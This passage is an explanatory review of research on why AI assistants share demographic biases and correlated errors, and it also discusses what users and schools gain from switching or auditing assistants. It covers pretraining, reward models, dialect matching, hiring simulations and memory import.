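The results for shared models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues trained classifiers to spot earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities, some from scratch and some starting from CLIP, a large pretrained model. The classifiers trained from scratch were the most homogeneous, although the hypothesis predicted that the CLIP-based ones would be. The researchers suggest that the classifiers trained from scratch had learned quirks of the photograph collection, and that CLIP's much broader training prevented this in the others.

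The text experiments, built on a language model called RoBERTa, fitted the hypothesis better. Classifiers that left RoBERTa unchanged were more homogeneous than those that retrained it. But retraining less than 0.1 per cent of its parameters produced about as much homogenisation as retraining all of them, so how much two systems share does not reliably predict how alike they will be.

In the census experiment, the classifiers failed the same individuals more often than chance would predict, but the figures for racial groups stayed close to 1, the value expected by chance. Shared components can therefore make systems fail the same people without making them fail the same groups.

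### Overlapping web text

Models pick up stereotypes very early in pretraining. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 snapshots of models taken during training. They checked which sentence in a pair the model gave a higher probability, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" or the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". In the smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7 per cent of pretraining. It then changed little, even in post-training.

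The bias seems to come from the training text. Yahia and colleagues counted how often the words in each stereotype occurred together in samples of the training data. At the start of training, these counts had no relation to the model's preferences. From about step 2,000, the model leaned more towards the stereotypes that were more common in the data.

In one comparison, 25 models trained on different mixtures of text had broadly similar profiles of bias. Removing Reddit from the training text brought gender scores closer to neutral on both bias tests but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two. Ten models that differed only in their random starting point had similar overall scores, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points. That category has few test sentences, so much of the variation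 may be noise, but even models trained on identical data may not have identical biases.

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, by Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), reports tests of 16 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Aya and Mistral families, with 1.9 billion data points. Each test sentence contained enough information to settle its classification, such as whether a government was credible, and only the name of the politician, country or company changed. All the families favoured left-wing politicians over right-wing ones and rich Western countries over the Global South, and asking in Russian or Chinese didn't reverse this.

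Elbouanani and colleagues report that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, reduces bias from 0.432 to 0.346 on their scale. The effect size is tiny, at 0.086, and they print the same two averages for a different quantity, the variation between languages, so one of the results is probably a mistake. The stronger finding is that the bias runs in the same direction across model families. This fits the web-text explanation, since Chinese, French and American companies all train on a lot of English text.

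Both studies are about how models represent the people and things they are asked about, and neither tests whether some users get worse answers. A model that associates poverty with little schooling might simplify its explanation when told that the student is poor, but the studies did not include explanation tasks.

Pretraining can also make model families differ. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared how Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma answer questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "freedom", and Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The difference was already in the base models. The study tested values rather than attitudes to demographic groups, but it shows that two companies can train on much the same web text and still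 produce different models.

### Training on human preferences

Many developers do preference training with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new answers in their place. If many developers used similar reward models, their assistants could acquire the same bias after pretraining. Scores from different reward models agree in some respects, but their differences rule out a single common bias from this stage of training.

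In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put a sentence such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" before an answer and checked whether the reward model's score changed. They trained reward models from several base models on the same collections of Reddit advice. Before this training, the base models had different preferences. For example, Flan-T5 favoured "white" over "hispanic", and Falcon did the opposite. Afterwards, nearly all of them favoured "woman" over "man" and tended to favour "black" over the other racial labels.

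When Kumar and colleagues used Anthropic's preference data instead, the racial preference tended to reverse, with "white" scoring above "black". So models can acquire the same bias from shared preference data, or opposite biases from different data. The experiment shows how readily preference data can impose a bias, but because the label described the person answering rather than the person asking, it can't show which users would get worse explanations.

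Christian and colleagues found more lasting differences between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, which kept their separate values even when trained on the same preference data with the same procedure. The two results are compatible if preference data override a base model's leanings only on topics the data cover. Reddit advice contains many answers from people who mention who they are, but probably few one-word answers naming the greatest thing ever.

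Some evidence suggests that reward models share a pattern in whose opinions they favour. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with the survey answers of 60 groups of Americans and ranked the groups by how closely each model matched them. The rankings correlated at 0.67 on average across the models. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups, but 0.3 for ethnicity and 0.05 for citizenship. Three of the seven models came from one project, OpenAssistant, which may have raised the agreement. The models differed from one another on tests of stereotypes.

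Reward models can also score the same answer differently depending on the user's state of mind. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) gave reward models identical answers paired with different psychological profiles of the user. One model scored the answer highest when the user was vulnerable, while another scored it lowest for that same user. Developers who chose different reward models could therefore unintentionally push their assistants in opposite directions.

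### A disparity between users, traced through training

*Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of dialect, comes closest to tracking a difference in the treatment of users across the stages of training. Kou, Li and colleagues wrote 287 requests in several varieties of English and gave them to ten series of open models, with a snapshot from each stage. They measured how far the replies took on features of the user's own English, where 0 means not at all and 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did.

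The base version of OLMo-2-7B scored 0.171 for British spelling and 0.022 for African American English. Post-training reduced these scores to about 0.06 and almost zero, respectively. The finished model replies to everyone in mostly standard English, so someone reading its replies might conclude that training had affected all users equally.

Kou and colleagues then calculated how much each training stage had raised or lowered the probability of each of two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety of English and one in standard English. After adjusting for length and for how likely each reply already was, they found that preference training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten series. Supervised fine-tuning had the same tendency. The base model already matched the more prestigious varieties more closely,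 so post-training reinforced a ranking that pretraining had established.

Nine of the ten series come from the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the OLMo and Tülu models, so the ten results are not fully independent. Kou and colleagues also chose this test after registering their plans, and the test they had registered gave a clear result in only two of the ten series. But when they compared the base and finished versions of other companies' models, along with one more preference stage, 12 of the 14 comparisons showed an effect in the same direction and none showed a clear effect in the opposite direction.

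In their replies, five deployed chatbots all matched British spelling (0.089 to 0.207) more than African American English (no more than 0.009). They differed far more over Nigerian Pidgin, from 0.116 to 0.502, so the choice of chatbot matters for a Pidgin speaker who wants replies in Pidgin. Not every Pidgin speaker wants that, and a reply in standard English may explain the matter just as well. The study traces a difference in style, and nobody has yet traced differences in the level or completeness of explanations.

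### Convergence among capable models

Models might also become alike simply by becoming good at the same tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this, uses 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from the HELM collection, and 20 models' ratings of 1,800 résumé-job pairings.

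Two good models will often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both got wrong. On HELM, where each question has three wrong answers, the two models chose the same one 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

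A regression then estimated how many percentage points each factor added to the rate at which two models chose the same wrong answer.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

On Hugging Face, a shared company or architecture mattered somewhat more than accuracy. On HELM, which has more of the commercial models people choose between, accuracy mattered about six times as much as the company. Switching from one good assistant to another may therefore not avoid the first one's mistakes.

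Some of these shared answers were wrongly marked as mistakes, though. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examines seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer marked wrong. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Accurate models would be especially likely to agree on such questions. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't account for differences in question difficulty, which Jo and colleagues later found to explain much of the agreement.

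For the résumés, Kim and colleagues subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. The differences had an average correlation of about 0.65 between models. Part of this correlation arises because the same human rating is subtracted from both models' ratings. If the human rated an applicant too harshly, both models will appear too generous.

The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm used a model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people independently, only 0.75²⁰ of the applicants, or 0.3 per cent, would get no interview from any firm. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. That share rose only somewhat when the firms were restricted to one company's models or to the latest model from each company, but it rose far more when every firm used the same model.

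The 0.3 per cent is too low a benchmark, because some applicants were a poor fit and any sensible system would have rejected them. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire one person, applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job if the rankings were random, but only twice as likely if all the firms used the same model.

The evidence that models' biases become more alike as the models become more capable is weaker than the evidence that their errors do. Elbouanani and colleagues found that larger models had stronger biases about named politicians, countries and companies, averaging 0.105 compared with 0.076 for smaller models. These biases had the same direction across model families, which is consistent with convergence. But the difference in values between Llama and Gemma grew as the models got larger, and the more capable of the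 five tutors that Zhao and colleagues tested didn't lean the same way either.

### Models that learn from other models

Developers can train a model on answers written by another company's model, which is cheaper than paying people to write them. If the new model copies the other model's style, it may also copy its habit of simplifying answers for certain users. The two companies' assistants could then share a bias that neither company introduced.

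There is little direct evidence that models become alike by learning from one another's outputs. The most suggestive case in Kim and colleagues' data is Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which chose the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Neither company had announced any connection. By comparison, a Llama model that handles images agreed 97 per cent of the time with a closely related text-only Llama. The closer match between the Google and Writer products may mean that they ran on much the same model, which would be a simpler explanation than learning from outputs.

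A direct test would train several copies of one base model, each on a different assistant's answers to the same requests, and check whether the copies acquired their teachers' demographic gaps. It would also have to vary how often the requests contain cues about who the user is, because such cues are rare in ordinary training data. Kou and colleagues detected dialect in less than 1 per cent of the prompts in two public preference collections. They then added examples that rewarded replying in dialect, but the model's replies changed on features outside those examples only once the examples made up a third of the data. A student model might therefore learn little about how its teacher treats particular users unless the developer deliberately included such cues.

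### When shared errors fall on one group

Two models could make all the same mistakes and still treat rich and poor students equally, so correlated errors alone don't show that the models share a demographic bias. Kim and colleagues didn't compare demographic groups. To find out whether models share such a bias, an auditor has to check whether their shared errors affect one group more often than another.

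*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested hiring bias in ten open models from ten providers, each in a base and a post-trained version. The models chose between two applicants for a job. One applicant appeared in eight versions, with a name suggesting a Black or White man or woman and a graduation date suggesting an age under 35 or over 45. Each model made each choice 20 times.

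All ten post-trained models favoured the younger applicant, by between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points. Post-training had shifted eight of the ten against older applicants, and the average shift across all ten was 3.6 points. It did not consistently shift the models on race or gender. For OLMo, whose intermediate versions are public, Bone and colleagues traced the age bias mainly to supervised fine-tuning, the stage that also most improved the model's judgment of qualifications. Some of the shift may come from that improvement, because an earlier graduation date with the same qualifications could suggest slower career progress.

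Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the other person. Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent, mostly because the models agreed more about who was qualified. Demographic bias determined how exclusion was distributed, and 20.1 per cent of older applicants were excluded compared with 14.5 per cent of younger ones. Post-training widened the gap between the least and most excluded of the eight groups from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but reduced the ratio between their rates from 2.9 to 1.8.

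They also found that the correlation between the models' overall judgments of applicants rose by 0.377 after post-training, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.092. The second figure is probably too low. A rate based on 20 choices can have a standard error of 11 points, which is larger than most of the biases, and noise that large hides much of the similarity between models. The overall judgments average 160 choices each, so noise affects them much less.

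### Which causes the evidence can separate

When a provider publishes the base model, researchers can test whether a bias came from pretraining or post-training. Stereotypes and the ranking of dialects were present before post-training, while much of the age bias in hiring came later. Models trained on shared web text can still end up with different biases, since the further training that turned Qwen into TutorRL reversed some of Qwen's gaps.

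An experiment called cross-tuning can show whether a bias comes from pretraining or fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used it to study cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in reasoning and decisions. The researchers swapped the fine-tuning data between models with different patterns of bias. A bias that stays with the base model after the swap comes from pretraining, and one that moves with the data comes from fine-tuning. The study also measured the effect of randomness in training, and found that pretraining mattered most. The same design would work for the reading level of explanations. Suppose a Llama base model were fine-tuned on Qwen's data. If it then simplified its explanations for low-income students as much as Qwen does, and an ordinary Llama didn't, the cause would be the fine-tuning data.

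Other causes are harder to separate. Larger models usually train on more web text, so a bias that grows with size could come from greater capability or from more thorough learning of the same text. Preference training also overlaps with learning from other models, because the answers that people compare are often written by a model, as in the Anthropic collection that Kumar and colleagues used. If two companies train on the same collection of this kind, their models pick up both the judges' preferences and the tendencies of the model that wrote the answers.

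Another possible cause, unrelated to training, is the audit's own request to tailor the explanation, as in the test by Weissburg and colleagues. An auditor can find out how much the request contributed by removing it, with closed models as well as open ones. Testing base models wouldn't settle this, because they follow instructions poorly. Tracing a gap to a stage of training is much harder with a closed model, because its provider doesn't release the earlier versions.

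## What a user gains by changing assistant

Someone who has had a poor answer from one assistant needs to know how likely the next one is to fail them too, whatever the cause. Suppose each of k assistants disadvantages a person with probability p. With probability c, a common cause settles the outcome for all of them at once, so either every assistant disadvantages the person or none does. Otherwise, their outcomes are independent. The chance that all k assistants disadvantage the person is

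cp + (1 − c)pᵏ

In this model, c is also the correlation between the outcomes of any two assistants. When p is 0.6, the chance that a user finds no assistant that avoids unequal answers is as follows.

| Assistants tried | c = 0 | c = 0.4 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 46% | 55% |
| 3 | 22% | 37% | 52% |
| 10 | 1% | 24% | 48% |

When c is 0.8, the chance of being disadvantaged by every assistant never falls below 48 per cent (c times p), however many the person tries. Someone disadvantaged by the first assistant has a 40 per cent chance of doing better with a second if the outcomes are independent, but only an 8 per cent chance if c is 0.8.

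The formula assumes that all the assistants have the same p, that every pair is equally correlated, and that an answer either disadvantages the person or doesn't. If one assistant had a much lower p than the rest, finding it would matter more than trying many. The formula also treats the common cause as all-or-nothing. A cause that only raised the risk could produce the same correlation between pairs, but each extra assistant would then keep helping a little. The values of p and c are illustrative, and the group averages that most audits publish aren't enough to calculate c.

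### How often deployed systems fail the same person

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured this kind of overlap in older commercial systems. It used records of services that judged whether a text was positive or negative, named the emotion on a face, or recognised a spoken command. For each task, three companies' services had labelled the same examples every year from 2020 to 2022. The records covered eleven collections of examples, and the companies included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu.

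Toups and colleagues arranged the results in a failure matrix, with a row for each example and a column for each service. A cell is 1 if the service got the example wrong and 0 if it was right. A row of all 1s is a systemic failure, meaning that every service got the example wrong. They compared the number of these rows with the number expected if the services failed independently, calculated from the product of the three failure rates. The table shows results for five of the eleven collections.

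| Collection | Most accurate service fails | All three fail | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFNET (faces) | 27.7% | 17.8% | 3.2% |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| AMNIST (speech) | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| WAIMAI (text) | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| IMDB (text) | 13.6% | 4.3% | 1.4% |

In all eleven collections, the three services failed together, and succeeded together, more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In many collections, about half of the most accurate service's failures were systemic, meaning that the other two also failed. On DIGIT, when the most accurate service failed, at least one of the other two worked 41 per cent of the time, compared with the 88 per cent expected with independent failures.

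This comparison uses the simple null model that Jo and colleagues criticise for ignoring difficulty. Toups and colleagues chose it deliberately, arguing that what counts as hard depends on who is judging. They also found that, for difficulty to explain the results, about a quarter of the examples would have to be about 3.5 times as hard as the average. Sometimes every service failed on a face that nearly all human labellers read the same way.

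The yearly records also show that when a service improved, it mostly corrected errors that at least one rival had not made. On average, only 10 per cent of the examples that it newly got right were ones that both rivals got wrong, although such examples made up 27 per cent of those it could have corrected. A service can even become more accurate without reducing the number of systemic failures, the examples that every service gets wrong. Amazon's error rate on WAIMAI fell by 2.5 percentage points in a year, but its service corrected 78 systemic failures and created 78 new ones by failing on examples that only it had previously got right.

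Toups and colleagues looked for racial differences in how two AI models and two dermatologists classified 656 photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. For the darkest skin tones, both models misclassified the same photograph 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. For the lightest, they did so 1.5 points less often. With around 220 photographs per skin-tone group, chance could easily produce the 1.5-point difference but is very unlikely to produce the 8.2-point one. A second model's opinion was therefore less useful to patients with dark skin, for whom the models were also less accurate. The dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did, but by about the same amount for every skin tone.

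None of these systems wrote explanations. The closest later work on language models is about hiring and includes Kim and colleagues' simulated job market and Bone and colleagues' ten-model audit.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics exaggerate the harm of everyone using the same algorithm. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten end up without one, whether the employers share an algorithm or each use their own. Using different algorithms may change who is left out, but not how many. This objection holds for jobs because their number is fixed. But giving one student a good explanation doesn't leave fewer for others, so if assistants failed different students, more students could get a usable answer from at least one assistant.

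### Why more models may not mean more chances

Models trained on the same data can all fail the same people. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) work out whether someone with only one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. This depends on which kind of bad luck causes the failures.

Models can make the same error because their training data have the same gap. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group that a model can judge correctly only if it has seen a member of that group. A random sample of 1,000 people contains no members 37 per cent of the time. Every model trained on such a sample may reject a qualified member, and training ten more models on it won't help. More data reduces the chance of missing the group, to 5 per cent with 3,000 people and 0.7 per cent with 5,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in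 the worst case, every training method needs this extra data. They warn that running several models gives "false security" unless the data behind them are independent.

The other kind is randomness within training itself, and extra models help with it even when they are trained on the same data. Suppose a training method misjudges a person one time in ten, and training on a new data sample with the same random choices would change its judgment of that person only one time in 100. Cohen and colleagues' theorem then implies that, for at least 90 per cent of samples, the chance that three models trained separately on the same sample all misjudge the person is below 3 per cent.

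Two products are also more likely to fail the same person if they share a pretrained model. Suppose half of all pretrained models lead to products that fail a certain person 10 per cent of the time, and the other half to products that fail that person 50 per cent of the time. Two products built on separate models will both fail the person 9 per cent of the time on average, but two built on the same model will both do so 13 per cent of the time. A user who switches between two brands that run on the same model is in the second situation, often without knowing it.

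These proofs cover models that give yes-or-no answers, each with a correct value, and Cohen and colleagues leave text generation to future work. The comparison with assistants is also too optimistic about their remedy, which is more data. That works when the problem is a missing group, but more text from the same web would probably not remove a stereotype that the text contains.

### Switching without seeing the other answer

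Even when a fairer assistant exists, a user may not be able to tell which one it is. A low-income student, for example, sees only the explanation that the assistant wrote for a low-income student and can't compare it with what a high-income student would have received.

Assistants A and B had income gaps of 1.5 and 0.5 grades. If 100 low-income students use them, 50 each, and all of them switch, half get a gap one grade smaller and half get a gap one grade larger, so the average stays at 1.0. A student who picks an assistant at random also faces an expected gap of 1.0, and picking at random again doesn't change it. Switching everyone changes the average only when one assistant has more users. If 80 of the students start with A, the more biased assistant, the average falls from 1.3 to 0.7, and if 80 start with B, it rises from 0.7 to 1.3.

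Users could audit an assistant by asking it the same things under two descriptions of themselves, but they would need far more answers than most people would collect by hand. A user would need about 350 answers under each description to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between income groups as large as the one Gupta and colleagues measured on engineering-entrance problems. Detecting a gap of 1.5 grades, with the same spread between answers, would still take 28 under each description. Asking matched questions would reduce these numbers, but two or three tries would still be too few.

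Users can notice some failures without comparing answers. A student can see that an assistant has refused to answer, or that an explanation stops before the result, and can switch without knowing whether bias was the cause. The calculation with p and c describes this kind of user, who stays after a usable answer and switches after an unusable one. It doesn't describe someone who gets friendly essay comments with little criticism, as in the audit by Tan and colleagues, because that person has no reason to switch.

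Asking two assistants the same question and keeping the fuller answer is reasonable, and it can get a student a better explanation. It doesn't show which assistant is fairer, because most of the visible difference will be in general style.

### How many people already use several assistants

Many people already have access to a second assistant. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots. Pew's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* gives the share of adults for each product: ChatGPT 44 per cent, Gemini 24, Copilot 17, Meta AI 14, Grok 8, Claude 6 and Character.ai 3. These shares add up to 116 per cent, so the average chatbot user has used about 2.3 of the seven.

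Kaye, in *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?*, reports a higher figure from a survey for the company Inflection AI of 1,000 Americans who had used a chatbot in the previous week. On average, they used, or had once used regularly, 4.2 chatbots, and they used 1.8 at least once a day. The median number used daily was one, so a minority of heavy users raises the average. The survey also counted Siri as a chatbot, and its respondents came from a panel of people paid to take online surveys.

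People who use several assistants may still get only one answer to each question. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* describes people choosing a different assistant for each task. A student who uses Gemini for shopping and ChatGPT for physics, for example, gets only one explanation of a circuit. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* reports that most people first use conversational AI through a single dominant platform. The surveys therefore suggest that many users could switch easily, but not that they compare answers.

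### When the memory moves too

A user who changes assistants can now transfer much of what the old one stored, which may include the facts that led to unequal answers. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) announced in March that Google's Gemini would import memories and whole chat histories from rival products. Its examples of the information Gemini would then have are interests, a sibling's name and "where you grew up". Google was still promoting the feature in late November (*ICYMI*, 2026). According to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), Meta also accepts chat files from other services, while Claude accepts a summary of the old assistant's memory.

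The old assistant usually writes that summary itself. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* gives typical steps, in which the user copies a prompt from Claude, pastes it into ChatGPT, and pastes the reply back into Claude. 蘇 (2026), in *換AI不用重教一次！*, a guide from the Taiwanese magazine *Business Next*, offers a prompt for moving from Claude to ChatGPT that begins with a request for the user's identity, work, team and long-term goals. The guide advises readers to check the file and delete personal details they don't want to pass on.

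A summary like this could make a user's identity more obvious to the new model than to the old one. In the test by Tonneau and colleagues, two of the three models nearly always recognised a user's race from a memory note, but none could usually infer it from an earlier conversation. If the old assistant condenses a year of scattered hints into one sentence about the user's identity, it turns a weak cue into a strong one. It may also pass on a wrong guess, and in most of Zhao and colleagues' tests, the gap between girls and boys was larger when the tutor had the student's gender wrong.

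This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which imported a memory and then measured the new assistant's explanations. They do suggest caution about the common impression that a new model is the reason answers improve after a switch. Someone who switches without importing anything changes both the model and the stored profile. Any improvement may come from the empty memory, which the user could have had without switching.

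According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the import tool isn't available to people under 18, anyone signed in with a work or school account, or users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Most schoolchildren who switch to Gemini will therefore start with an empty memory, but their messages will still show the same spelling, dialect and choice of topics.

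### Steps that don't require a new assistant

If assistants share a bias because they react to the same cue, removing the cue should help with all of them, and switching assistants would not help. The simplest way to remove it is to leave identity out of the request. Several audits in effect tested this by including a version of the request with no description of the user. In the test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Claude Opus refused less often without a biography than when the biography described a less educated non-native speaker. In Haq and Saldías's test, Gemma gave fewer evasive replies when there was no biography.

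Leaving out identity doesn't remove the effect of wording, since OLMo-2 reacted strongly to wording without ever inferring the user's race. Identity details are also sometimes relevant, as a person's age is to the dose of a medicine. A student who prefers plain English can ask for short sentences and every step of the working, rather than supply a label from which the assistant would have to guess those needs.

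There is good evidence that users can control the reading level of an explanation by stating the level they want. In Weissburg and colleagues' test, asking for a college-level explanation instead of one for a teenager raised the reading level by about three grades, or seven times the 0.43-grade income gap mentioned above. The test did not show whether a rich and a poor student who both ask for a college-level explanation would get equally complete ones.

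Asking the model to be fair seems to help less than asking for an explanation at a particular level. Veldanda's fairness instructions didn't significantly shrink the differences between explanations, though the test could have missed a reduction in real bias. A request for a particular level is more specific, and the user can check whether the model followed it.

A student who doesn't know what level to ask for can request several versions of an answer, such as short, standard and technical ones. In parts of the audits by Weissburg and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues, the model had to choose a level for a described student, and the disparity arose in that choice. A student who receives all three versions makes the choice instead, and can see that a fuller version exists. The versions might still differ between groups in what they leave out, and a limit on the answer's length would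 leave less room for each.

Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT created from it, according to OpenAI's help pages. To remove a fact, the user has to delete both the saved memory and the original chat, then check for the same fact in the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), stored files and connected apps. The change can take time to appear. Comparisons between requests with and without a biography give some reason to expect different answers once the fact is gone, but they used isolated requests rather than a real account with months of history, where the same fact may remain in another form.

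All of these steps are easier than switching, and a user can combine them with a switch. However, they leave the work to the person who gets worse answers, who may not suspect that any work is needed.

### Schools and other institutional buyers

Before buying an AI tutor, a school can send each candidate product the same questions with different descriptions of the pupil and compare the answers. Pupils can't make this comparison because they see only the answers given to them. A clinic or an advice service can test assistants in the same way.

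The school's choice also matters more because pupils generally have to use whatever it buys, which reduces their options from the k assistants in the opening calculation to one. An uninformed pupil choosing between Assistants A and B faces an expected gap of 1.0 grades. A school that audits and picks B lowers the gap to 0.5 for everybody, while a school that picks A without checking raises it to 1.5.

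An imperfect audit can still help the school choose. If the school asks enough questions to measure each product's gap with a standard error of 0.25 grades, it will rank A and B correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. If the true gaps were 0.6 and 0.5 grades, it would choose correctly only about 61 per cent of the time, but a wrong choice would leave pupils with a gap only 0.1 grades larger.

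The more serious danger is trusting the score of the product that tests best. If ten products all have a true gap of 0.5 and the school measures each with the same standard error, the lowest of the ten results will be about 0.12 on average. The school would think it had found a nearly unbiased tutor when all ten were equally biased. Retesting the chosen product on new questions would correct the error, and the school should do this before telling parents that the product is fair.

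The school should test the complete product with the same pupil data that its software will send. It can often remove demographic cues too, by withholding family income and first language unless the tutor needs them, so that pupils don't have to manage those cues themselves. A contract can require the supplier to name the model version and give notice before changing it, so that the school knows when to repeat the test.

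If an AI tutor fails some pupils, a school may not help them by buying a second one from a different company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that a different provider or design is weak evidence that two models will fail independently. It recommends measuring how the models' behaviour is related and checking this against actual failures. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning didn't reduce shared failures once the paper's own measure of diversity was held roughly constant.

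A school can measure how often two tutors fail the same pupils by trying both on its pupils' real questions, asking teachers which explanations are usable, and recording each tutor's failures in a small table. Suppose the first tutor fails 20 of 100 pupils. One possible backup also fails 20, including 12 of the same pupils, while another fails 25 but only 5 of the same ones. The second backup is worse on average, but it is the better choice here because it leaves 5 pupils without a usable explanation instead of 12. The school should also check who those five are, because if they are all still learning English, that group is still getting worse help than the other pupils.
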